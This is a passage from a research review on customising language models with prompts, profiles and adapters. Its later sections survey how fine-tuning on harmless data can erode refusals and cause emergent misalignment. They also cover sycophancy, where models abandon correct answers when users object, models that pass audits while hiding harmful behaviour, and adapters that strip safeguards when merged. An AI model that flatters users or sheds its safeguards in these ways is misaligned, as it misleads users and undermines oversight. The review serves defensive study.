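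A written account of someone's tastes can replace a lot of behavioural data. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues had GPT-5 rank products and books for users based on their past reviews, and compared it with collaborative filtering, which learns from the recorded choices of many people. Collaborative filtering needed between 800,000 and 10 million interactions to match GPT-5 on Amazon data, and between 300,000 and 1 million on Goodreads. Unlike a click, which records one choice, a review gives reasons that apply to other items. Combining the two kinds of data worked better than any single model.

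A model might not use what the prompt says about the user. *PMRecBench* (2026), which tests agents that recommend items, examined 125 failures from five models. In most, the agent ranked the options by the query alone, although it had the user's history. In some, the agent's reasoning mentioned the conflict with the user's preferences, but the agent did not change its ranking.

Models also commonly bring up personal details when they are irrelevant. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a user who asked what the time value of money is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defined it correctly, then brought in the user's age, internship and tight budget. The paper reports that adding profiles and retrieved memories worsened performance on irrelevant personalisation by an average of 45.9% across 13 models. An adapter doesn't obviously avoid this problem, since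 it also affects every answer.

### Does customising teach a model, or elicit what it can already do?

In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen model a description of a user's preferences, written by a person who had examined the user's past interactions. The model's answers became substantially more personalised. The researchers suggest that pretrained models can already behave in many of the ways that different users want, so customising them mostly means eliciting the right behaviour.

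Their system, LatentPersonal, applies this idea to an adapter:

W′ = W + B diag(z)A

All users share B and A. The list z has one number for each feature that A computes, and each number strengthens, weakens or reverses its feature for a particular user. A small network called an encoder produces z from a few of the user's interactions, so adding a new user requires no training. PLUME gives each user a full matrix in place of z, so it can mix features as well as scale them.

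In training, the encoder sees some of each user's interactions and the system measures its loss on others. Chen and colleagues add a penalty:

L = task loss + β D(q(z)‖N)

Here q(z) is the encoder's distribution over z, N is a standard normal distribution, and D is the KL divergence. The penalty discourages the encoder from storing details that are specific to the given interactions and don't help with new ones.

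The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on four benchmarks. HiCUPID tests whether an assistant uses information from earlier conversations, PersonaMem tests preferences that a user has only implied, and PIR pairs questions with descriptions of invented people. The ratings measure how personalised the content is. Without personalisation, they were 3.57 on HiCUPID, 4.18 on PRISM, 5.01 on PersonaMem and 4.08 on PIR.

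| Benchmark | Method | Rating, 1 example | Rating, 8 examples | ROUGE-1, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | Examples in the prompt | 3.85 | 5.52 | .193 |
| HiCUPID | Ordinary LoRA | 5.57 | 6.26 | .398 |
| HiCUPID | LatentPersonal | 5.95 | 6.24 | .416 |
| PRISM | Examples in the prompt | 4.11 | 5.84 | .301 |
| PRISM | Ordinary LoRA | 4.05 | 5.23 | .264 |
| PRISM | LatentPersonal | 4.28 | 5.79 | .305 |
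| PersonaMem | Examples in the prompt | 4.87 | 6.39 | .276 |
| PersonaMem | Ordinary LoRA | 5.97 | 6.40 | .345 |
| PersonaMem | LatentPersonal | 6.14 | 6.42 | .372 |
| PIR | Examples in the prompt | 4.19 | 6.51 | .308 |
| PIR | Ordinary LoRA | 4.28 | 6.67 | .385 |
| PIR | LatentPersonal | 4.38 | 6.58 | .385 |

A single example in the prompt barely helped, and on two benchmarks it slightly lowered the rating. With eight examples, prompting came within 0.1 of LatentPersonal's rating on every benchmark except HiCUPID. With only one example, changing the weights worked better than prompting, even though one would expect it to need more data. LatentPersonal's shared matrices had already learned from other users, whereas the prompted model had only the one example.

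On HiCUPID, replacing a user's numbers with another user's or with the population average gave worse results. Gradually mixing two users' numbers shifted the model's performance smoothly from one user towards the other.

The eliciting account is plausible for tone, format and emphasis, and would explain why LINEUP needs to fit only eight numbers to each person. But the experiment with the written description shows only that the model can behave as the user wants when the prompt describes that behaviour. Training LatentPersonal's shared matrices on many people's data could have taught the model something new. The account also can't cover facts about a person, which the model must get from the prompt or from training.

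### What happens when a person's reading goes into the weights?

In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model an individual's knowledge. They collected the Google search histories of 515 German speakers, downloaded the linked pages and built a text corpus for each person. They then trained a rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-0.6B for each of 150 of these people, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. The only training objective was to predict the next token in the person's corpus.

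Training an adapter on one person's history lowered the loss by 0.380 per token on unseen pages from that history and by 0.273 on other people's pages, so about 72% of the improvement was general and 28% was specific to the person.

The participants had also answered 36 multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, and Wigbels and colleagues tested whether each adapter made the model answer like its owner. They scored each option by how much the question raised the probability of its text:

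s = log P(option | question) − log P(option | "Answer:")

Both terms are averages per token. The second corrects for the model's tendency to assign certain phrases a high probability regardless of the question. Without that correction, the adapters seemed to raise the share of answers that matched the person's from 27.1% to 32.1%. With it, the share went from 33.7% to 32.9%, not a significant change.

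The adapters raised the model's share of correct answers by about 7 percentage points. But when a person had answered wrongly, the probability the model gave their answer fell from 27.4% to 23.0%. Retrieving the five most relevant passages from the corpus added almost nothing, with or without an adapter. One possible reason is that people forget much of what they read, so a browsing history contains knowledge its owner doesn't have.

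The adapted models also lost the ability to follow instructions. On a set of control questions, they did no better than chance when asked for the letter of the right answer, even though they scored the text of the right option highest 70% to 72% of the time. Wigbels and colleagues had expected this, because training on narrow running text without mixing in general material often damages instruction-following. OPPU trains mostly on pairs of requests and answers, which should reduce the problem. A developer who wants a model to know what is in someone's documents therefore has little reason to train on the raw text, at least with a model this small.

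### Habits and stated preferences

*Steerable Chatbots* notes that lay users struggle to convey their preferences in prompts, and instead adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. A system that learns from users' behaviour doesn't need them to describe their preferences.

Agah (2026), *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, provides some evidence about who benefits from each approach. Agah compared numerical summaries of people's viewing on a streaming platform with profiles written by a language model. The numerical summaries predicted better for the people with habitual tastes, about four-fifths of users, while the written profiles were better for people whose next choices differed in subject from their past ones. This resembles the results on film tags, where adapters helped most with choices that people made repeatedly, although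 Agah's numerical summaries were not adapters.

Spotify describes listeners with both written taste profiles and numerical summaries. *Textual User Taste* (Damianou, 2026) reports that the company has given written profiles to millions of listeners. Adding these to the numerical summaries improved a measure of search ranking by 2.2% and a measure of predicting future tracks by 0.6%. The written profiles worked well for requests for more of something, but negation and short-term changes in taste caused problems.

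### Cost and speed of update

A prompt costs something on every request, while an adapter costs most when the developer trains it. As a rough rule, a model with N weights needs 2N arithmetic operations to read a token, and 4N to train an adapter on one, because training also works backwards through the frozen layers. If the history has T tokens, training makes e passes through it, and the alternative is to add p tokens to every prompt, the two costs are equal after this many requests:

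n = 2Te / p

For a history of 100,000 tokens, three training passes and 1,000 extra tokens per prompt, it takes n = 600 prompts for the adapter to save as much compute as its training used. If a 200-token profile would do, n rises to 3,000. An operator who retrains the adapter every month has to reach n within the month. The server can also store its intermediate results for an unchanging profile and reuse them, which further reduces the compute the prompt needs. Serving a different adapter to each user in a batch adds overhead that the formula leaves out.

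In Chen and colleagues' test with up to eight interactions, ordinary LoRA took about 0.37 seconds to adapt, Profile-to-PEFT took 0.05 seconds, and LatentPersonal took 0.02 to 0.07 seconds. Slow updating is therefore no longer a strong objection to adapters in general, though it still applies to those that need training on a long history.

A change to a written profile takes effect on the next request, but someone has to notice that it is needed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests for several related failures, including "staleness" (acting on a preference the user no longer has) and "epistemic overreach" (which includes basing an answer on a guess about the user without saying that it is a guess).

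### Inspecting, correcting and deleting

A user can read and correct a written profile, but nobody can read preferences from an adapter's weights in the same way. This advantage exists only if the product shows users the text. *Promptile* (2026), a system that lets people reuse parts of their old prompts, notes that many personalised products store information and adapt their output in the background. If users can see the stored preferences at the moment of use, they can keep, revise or discard each one depending on whether it fits the task.

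Written preferences can also move between models, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was made for. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* proposes a "Human Context Protocol" that would let people keep their preferences in plain language, choose which parts each AI system could see, and withdraw access later.

Text that the user can read is also easy for a company to use for other purposes. If a user opts in to personalised advertising, ChatGPT uses non-sensitive information from past conversations to choose advertisements, according to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. People may also share such information too readily. In *Personalization in Practice*, a study of 1,200 people by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, a $0.40 incentive made participants twice as likely to share sensitive data from a chatbot's memory.

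Deleting one fact is also easier with text, because the operator can remove the record and any summary that repeats it, with no retraining. Deleting everything about a person is about equally easy with a text profile or a separate adapter.

### How good are the tests?

ROUGE measures how many words a text shares with a reference, whatever those words mean. If a journalist's headline was "City bans cars from centre", "Council to pedestrianise downtown" would get a ROUGE-1 of zero, while the nonsensical "Centre bans city from cars" would get full marks. LatentPersonal's results show how misleading this can be. On PIR with eight examples, prompting scored far lower than LatentPersonal on ROUGE-1 (.308 against .385) but nearly the same on the rating (6.51 against 6.58). On HiCUPID, LatentPersonal's ROUGE-1 was .416 with both one and eight examples, although its rating rose. Much of an adapter's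 advantage on ROUGE may come from learning the usual length and format of the reference answers.

LaMP is a limited guide to real use. It focuses on what people once wrote or chose, and OPPU's tests used very active users. LaMP also tests one kind of task at a time, so it can't show whether an adapter that learns someone's film tags also makes their emails worse. Many of its records were public, so recent models may have seen some of the answers in pretraining.

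Wigbels and colleagues found a sign of that last problem in their own test. Their base model answered 41.7% of the published questions correctly but only 29.2% of the unpublished ones, while the participants did about equally well on both.

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges instead. *PersonaFactor* (2026), for example, still uses LaMP, but adds a related benchmark on which a language model grades long answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found only a modest correlation between learned reward models' scores and people's own ratings of personalisation. In the Personalized Soups experiment, GPT-4 and the human judges disagreed about which method was best. An automated judge can compare versions of a system cheaply, but if one version scores only slightly higher, that is weak evidence that people would notice a difference.

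Tests in people's own accounts are more realistic. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users put benchmark questions to their own assistants, and argue that standard tests miss how personalised products behave. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people each asked the same questions twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The two answers without memory show how much the model varies by chance, so researchers can attribute any larger difference between answers with and without memory to memory itself. The same design would work for testing an adapter.

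### Which conclusions hold for current frontier models?

Most experiments with personal adapters used models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Prompting methods are easier to test on larger models, and *PersonaFactor* includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But outside researchers can't add an adapter to a closed model unless its developer lets them. The published comparisons therefore mostly show whether adapters beat prompts on small models.

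The practical differences in inspection, portability and deletion don't depend on the model's size. Putting explicit preferences and facts in the prompt should also still help with larger models, since stronger models follow instructions better, although *PMRecBench* shows that they still don't do so reliably. Suh and colleagues' largest model had a smaller gain on the Pew questions, which suggests that the size of an adapter's advantage over prompting is the result least likely to hold for larger models.

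Changing the weights still makes sense when someone has many examples of a habit that is hard to describe, or when an organisation runs the same complicated procedure thousands of times. It also makes sense for a small model on a phone, where long prompts use a lot of the available computing power and the existing experiments are directly relevant. For one person using a frontier assistant, the evidence favours starting with a written description and a few examples, and training an adapter only if those fail on the person's own requests.

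### What do companies offer now?

Consumer assistants adapt to users mainly through stored information and instructions. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, while Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. These products can serve everyone with the same weights.

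Fine-tuning is more common among organisations, which have more data and more repetitive work than a single user. The Baseten customers whose data O'Neill and colleagues used are an example. An organisation can train an open-weight model without anyone's permission and keep it as long as it likes. With a closed model, the organisation relies on the developer to offer fine-tuning and keep the underlying version in service.

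Some start-ups aim for closer personalisation. According to Hornstein, First Person Labs believes that models can become more personal than current memory features make them. mEinstein (2025) advertises an app that keeps an evolving model of the user's persona on their device and gives users the option to contribute LoRA weights to improve specialised models without sending their raw histories. This comes from the company's own press release, so it is evidence of what mEinstein intends to sell, not of how well the product works.

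## Does customising a model weaken its safety or honesty?

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests and to correct users who are wrong. These behaviours depend on the same weights that customisation changes, so training a model on a person's emails or a company's manuals can weaken them even if the new data is harmless. How much they weaken depends on the data, the method and the amount of training.

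### Why harmless data can erode refusals

The fine-tuning loss measures how well a model reproduces the answers in the new dataset and has no term for preserving anything else the model has learned. If the dataset contains only helpful answers, nothing in the training maintains the model's tendency to refuse, and a general shift towards answering can lower the loss.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. The share with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened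 safety more.

Guo, Chen and colleagues reported similar tests on newer models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026). The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Method | Before training | 100 Alpaca examples | 5,000 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full fine-tuning | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
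| Qwen2.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

LoRA did far less damage, but training on as few as 100 examples can still make a model less safe. Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it gave no unsafe answers. They then used LoRA to train it on 100 Alpaca examples, and 24.5% of its answers were unsafe.

The full fine-tuning was also harsher than most developers would want, and its damage extended well beyond refusals. With 100 examples, it cut Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000, the score fell to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the score never fell below 65%.

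Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them. The best evidence is that starting the response with the opening words of a refusal cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, with no further training. They also copied the internal state of the original model's last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence because a model computes its next token directly from that state, so copying it should restore the refusal wherever in the model the damage is.

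Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights during training. They first trained a copy of the model on unsafe answers to find which way its weights move as it becomes unsafe. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights drifted steadily in the same direction. Its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1. This could explain why a short LoRA run looks harmless and a long one doesn't.

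*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found a milder effect from ordinary data. The researchers fine-tuned three models with three to eight billion weights and rated their responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. After training on Alpaca data, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It averaged 2.82 after training on ordinary helpful answers to other harmless requests, which it had been inclined to refuse. The other two models reached 2.56 and 2.08. The researchers conclude that when a model learns to answer harmless requests instead of refusing them, it can start answering harmful ones too.

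The two papers disagree less about ordinary data than they seem to. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe using LoRA in several experiments, and Guo and colleagues' standard models also kept their refusals after a short LoRA run.

The result about refused requests may matter more for customisation. A nurse's history could include legitimate questions about overdoses, and a crime novelist's, questions about poisons. If the base model tends to refuse these, an adapter trained on helpful answers to them might weaken its other refusals too. Neither paper tested real people's histories, so the size of this risk is unknown.

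### Emergent misalignment

Losing refusals means a model helps with harmful requests it would once have declined. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when models they had trained on code with security flaws also gave harmful responses in conversations that weren't about code.

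Broad misalignment after fine-tuning depends partly on the apparent purpose of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found the misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The 2026 paper traces the misalignment to a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these patterns throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a copy that had not been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%.

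Emergent misalignment has appeared even with rank-1 adapters, so using a small adapter does not protect against it. However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had almost finished learning the task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that competing explanations of emergent misalignment are hard to compare because they are based on different data, models and training methods.

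Most people's emails and film ratings are harmless, unlike flawed code and bad medical advice. The closest evidence on harmless data comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 answers about a single subject, such as economics, music or workplace policy, and tested it on other subjects. One dataset had 100 answers about music in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country. After training on it, the model gave extreme responses to 51% of open questions about social groups, compared with none before.

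More businesslike data also shifted the political leaning of the model's answers. Fifty answers to personnel questions, written like a consultant's advice, moved its answers on other subjects left 90% as far as openly left-leaning economics answers did. Sixty-two answers to business and finance questions moved them left or right, depending on the slant of the data, about three-quarters as far as the corresponding economics answers did.

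Graham and colleagues also put five training examples in the original model's prompt. This moved its answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but usually by much less on subjects outside the examples. The comparison is uneven because the fine-tuned models had seen 10 to 40 times as many examples.

These results make it plausible that an adapter could pick up a person's apparent politics from their taste in music and apply it to other subjects. But the researchers gave the datasets a more consistent slant than real people have. The shifts were smaller when the training answers had an ordinary assistant's tone and when the researchers trained Gemma-3 12B with LoRA. On an independent set of opinion questions, GPT-4.1's partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 or 0.07. An adapter trained on one person's real history could well have a weaker effect and would need to be tested separately.

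### Does a warmer model agree too much?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Customisation could encourage it, because many people want a friendly assistant and like being told they are right.

The most cited figure is that training on warm answers raises sycophancy by 11 percentage points, from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*). The researchers had a language model rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone while keeping the content. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models on the rewritten conversations, using LoRA for the open ones. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives more detail on the training.

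The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models' on plain questions, 11.9 points higher when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. Most of that 11-point gap in error rate is present even when the user states no false belief, which adds only about 4 points.

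Warmth seems to be the cause of the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Asking for warmth in the prompt also increased errors, but less consistently. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did, so a test of refusals would not have revealed the increase in errors.

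In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (June 2026), Cheung and Yang found that empathetic training data can also weaken refusals. They trained four models with LoRA on 1,431 conversations from each of several collections. In one collection, the users were sceptical, blunt and hard to please, traits that psychologists call low agreeableness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models complied with.

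| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| General empathetic conversations | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 89.7 |
| Emotional support | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 | 84.7 |
| Users low in agreeableness | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

Cheung and Yang then rewrote one set of conversations in different ways. When they made only the users less agreeable, the models became safer but lost their warmth. When they also made the assistant's replies warm and calming, the models kept both the added safety and the warmth. This suggests that a model can learn to be kind without learning to give in, if its training includes friendly replies to difficult people.

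Llama's large improvement is the least reliable result, because Cheung and Yang chose low agreeableness from ten options using that model and the same test. They also measured compliance with harmful requests rather than agreement with false beliefs. These results therefore don't show that their method reduces sycophancy, though it may.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

Training can increase sycophancy even when no example displays it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (August 2026) asked the open model OLMo-3-7B factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

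The preference data consisted of pairs of answers, and in about half of them Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Preference training rewards whatever makes the preferred writer's answers more likely than the other's, and this can include traits too faint to see in any single answer. Across 15 pairs of writers, sycophancy after training rose with

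ln(s₁ / s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the rates at which the preferred and rejected writers gave in. This ratio explained 76% of the variation. With only the pairs from the two Qwen models, OLMo gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone caused less than half of the increase in sycophancy. This favours ordinary fine-tuning on a person's own texts over preference pairs written by language models. Developers who use such pairs, as Jang and colleagues did for Personalized Soups, should check how sycophantic the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers are. Removing suspicious examples didn't help much, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

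### Adviser or social peer

Giving a model information about its user also gives it more opportunities to agree with them. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (March 2026) tested how personalisation affects nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They personalised the models only by describing an invented user's age, education, personality and other traits in the prompt. They didn't change any weights, so their results don't show what an adapter would do.

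Personal information generally made the models more emotionally supportive and more hesitant. Its effect on their independence depended on their role. They became more likely to challenge the user's framing of the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position when debating as a social peer. Personal information made no consistent difference on factual questions.

In longer debates, a model abandoned its position much more often when its opponent drew on personal experience. Kelley and Riedl used only one model for this test, and the opponent's arguments changed along with the personal information, so the arguments may explain part of the difference. Even so, the results are a reason to test a customised model in every role it will play. A model with an adapter that works well for financial advice might abandon its position too easily in a political discussion.

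### Faithfulness to a persona against harmlessness

Some users want a model to express particular values, but expressing them faithfully can be harmful. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (October 2026) measured this trade-off in *When Personas Become Harmful* by pairing controversial topics with personas that hold strong values. A language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for harm and for faithfulness to the persona. Responses counted as harmful if they violated principles of global citizenship drawn from UNESCO, such as respect for human rights and diversity.

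The researchers then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on revised responses that kept the persona's position but removed the harm. Each table cell gives harm first, then faithfulness.

| Model | No persona | Persona in the prompt | Persona, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | .11 / .40 | .62 / .81 | .37 / .73 |
| Gemma3-12B | .08 / .36 | .65 / .82 | .39 / .77 |
| Llama3.1-8B | .05 / .14 | .57 / .79 | .25 / .67 |
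| Qwen3-8B | .04 / .16 | .42 / .64 | .27 / .65 |
| Qwen3-14B | .03 / .18 | .62 / .84 | .25 / .64 |

On average, the training reduced harm by 47% and faithfulness by 11%. Much of the harm was therefore unnecessary for expressing the persona's values. Adding preference training reduced harm further in every model except Gemma3-4B, but it also made the other four models less faithful.

These figures describe a worst case, because an automated system repeatedly rewrote the topics and personas to provoke harmful responses. Typical users' values would provoke fewer. The scores also depend on UNESCO's principles, which some people would dispute.

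Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues also trained models with separate settings for safety and faithfulness. Across these settings, the models covered 23% to 28% more of the possible combinations of safety and faithfulness than the revised responses did. Part of this advantage arises because the models could produce responses at many settings, while each example had only one revised response. An operator could fix a minimum level of safety and let users adjust the rest, though the choice of minimum is a matter for rules on permissible customisation.

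### Mixing in safety data

The simplest defence is to train on some refusals of harmful requests along with the customer's data. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. When they added between 250 and 1,000 refusals to the dataset, the rate rose to only around 20%, so the refusals prevented less than half of the increase.

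Guo and colleagues got better results by training on safety examples afterwards. Ten safety examples eliminated unsafe answers from a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough for a model fine-tuned on 5,000. General test scores mostly held steady. A model that refused everything would also give no unsafe answers, so a developer should check that the repaired model still answers harmless requests.

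Mixing in safety examples takes little computation, even with thousands of adapters. Fifty 200-token examples total 10,000 tokens, which would add under two minutes to each training pass at the speed Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone. The practical difficulty is that the customer's data and the safety data must be in the same place, as *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) notes. A provider could send the safety examples to the user's device, but would then have to rely on the device to use them.

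Safety examples teach a model to refuse, and there is no reason to expect them to correct a political slant or sycophancy. Graham and colleagues instead added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, which doubled the amount of training. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and the right-leaning one still had a significant shift on 2 of 10 subjects.

### Constraining the update

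LoRA already limits how much a model can change, and most personal histories are closer to 100 examples than to 5,000, which is reassuring for the typical user. But people with the longest histories gain the most from an adapter and may also lose the most safety. Stopping training early takes no extra compute, although the best stopping point may differ between users.

Other methods try to restrict only the harmful part of the change. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proposes a constraint that adapts during training. Another method blocks the patterns linked to emergent misalignment. A developer could find these patterns once in the base model and block them for every adapter. A constraint may also remove something the user wanted, such as a blunt manner.

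Methods that share most of their parts between users constrain customisation in a different way. LINEUP fits only eight numbers to each person, which leaves little room for a user's data to damage the model. The shared factors could still be unsafe, but there are only 32 per task.

### Screening the training data

A filter for harmful content can miss many of the training examples that weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Llama Guard, a model that classifies harmful text, flagged none of these examples. A developer could instead run the base model on each request in the training data and look for requests that it tends to refuse but that are answered in the dataset. This requires generating one response per example, though Wang, Hu and colleagues found that training on such examples doesn't always weaken refusals of other requests.

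Wang, Zhang and colleagues give every example a risk score. They calculate how a single training step on the example would change each weight matrix, then compare this with the changes that make a model unsafe or safe:

risk = Σ [cos(ΔW, V₁) − cos(ΔW, V₂)]

The sum is over the adapted matrices. ΔW is the change the example would cause, V₁ is the unsafe direction and V₂ is the safe one. The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Scoring takes about as much computation as one training pass. An OPPU adapter trains for two or three passes, so scoring would add a third to a half to its training computation.

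Choosing safer fine-tuning examples may not be enough to keep a model safe. Guo and colleagues used an earlier method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. After full fine-tuning on them, the model still gave unsafe answers to 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after training on random examples. Screening also means inspecting people's private data, unless it runs on their own devices.

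### Testing every adapter

Testing the finished adapter catches problems whatever their cause, but testing many adapters takes a lot of work. Running Qi and colleagues' 330 requests on 10,000 adapters produces 3.3 million responses to judge, and the operator has to retest an adapter whenever it changes.

Shorter tests take less computing time but give less certain results. If an adapter passes 330 requests without a failure, its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 0.9% (with 95% confidence). If it is tested on only 30 and passes them all, the limit is about 10%. Testing a sample of adapters has the same weakness. If 300 randomly chosen adapters all pass, up to 1% of the rest could still be unsafe. In a service with a million users, each with their own adapter, that would be 10,000 people.

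Refusal tests also cover only one kind of behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models passed a refusal test, and nearly all of Graham and colleagues' politically shifted models kept their scores in mathematics. A reasonable minimum would add questions that contain false beliefs, a few debates, and opinion questions on subjects absent from the training data. Someone could still cheat these tests, since Qi and colleagues showed that a model can pass an audit and still have hidden harmful behaviour.

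*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) proposes predicting from an adapter's weights whether the model will comply with harmful requests. This would be much faster than testing the answers the model generates. If it proves reliable, an operator could check every adapter's weights and test answers only for the suspicious ones. An adapter that never leaves someone's phone would have to be tested on the phone.

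### Do safeguards survive when adapters are combined?

Customising a model does not always weaken its safety or honesty. However, *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters that are harmless separately can remove a model's safeguards when merged. Testing each adapter separately is therefore not enough for systems that mix them, such as Personalized Soups and Per-Pcs.

Testing every combination of adapters quickly becomes impossible. A thousand adapters make 499,500 pairs, before counting larger sets or different weightings. A router that changes the mixture from token to token adds even more combinations. An operator can test the combinations users receive most often and limit which adapters may be combined.

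*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) suggests putting safety training in its own adapter, which an operator could add to any model. One safety adapter for all users would take little work to maintain, and the operator could update it without retraining anyone's personal adapter. The operator would still have to test it in combination with the personal adapters it is meant to protect against.

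## What happens when different groups get models that behave differently, and what limits have been proposed?

Fragmentation occurs when customised versions of a model give materially different answers to the same question, depending on the user or group. It can happen even when every version passes its safety tests. The differences can range from a friendlier greeting to contradictory factual claims, and not all of them are harmful.

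### Which differences matter?

Suppose a city's retailers' association and cycling club each fine-tune the same base model on their members' writing. A member of each then asks their group's model whether the city should ban cars from its centre. The two models could differ in six ways.

| Difference | Retailers' model | Cyclists' model | Is it a problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Brief and formal | Chatty | No |
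| Emphasis | Mostly deliveries and trade | Mostly safety and clean air | Sometimes |
| Value judgement | Livelihoods come first | Safe streets come first | Only if the user doesn't know the model takes sides |
| Factual claim | Trade fell after a ban elsewhere | Trade rose after the same ban | Yes |
| Refusal | Won't draft a petition for the ban | Won't draft one against it | Yes |
| Quality of service | Describes the current proposal | Describes last year's | Yes |

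The two factual claims can't both be true, so at least one model is misinforming its users. Refusals can reasonably differ between groups with different needs, since a model for schoolchildren should decline more requests than one for doctors. But each of these models withholds ordinary political help from members who disagree with their own group. Poor service is the hardest problem to notice, because a member who uses only one model has nothing to compare it with.

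Gârbacea proposes that a model may adapt freely where the effects fall mainly on the user, but must treat everyone alike on factual accuracy, safety and harm to others. Value-laden topics fall in between and require transparency and user control. This division is sensible, but it lets models adapt what they emphasise as freely as their tone, which seems too lenient. If shops lost trade for a year after a ban and then recovered, one model could mention only the loss and another only the recovery. Both answers would be accurate, but the two groups would come away with opposite beliefs about the ban's effect.

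### How fragmentation could harm a society

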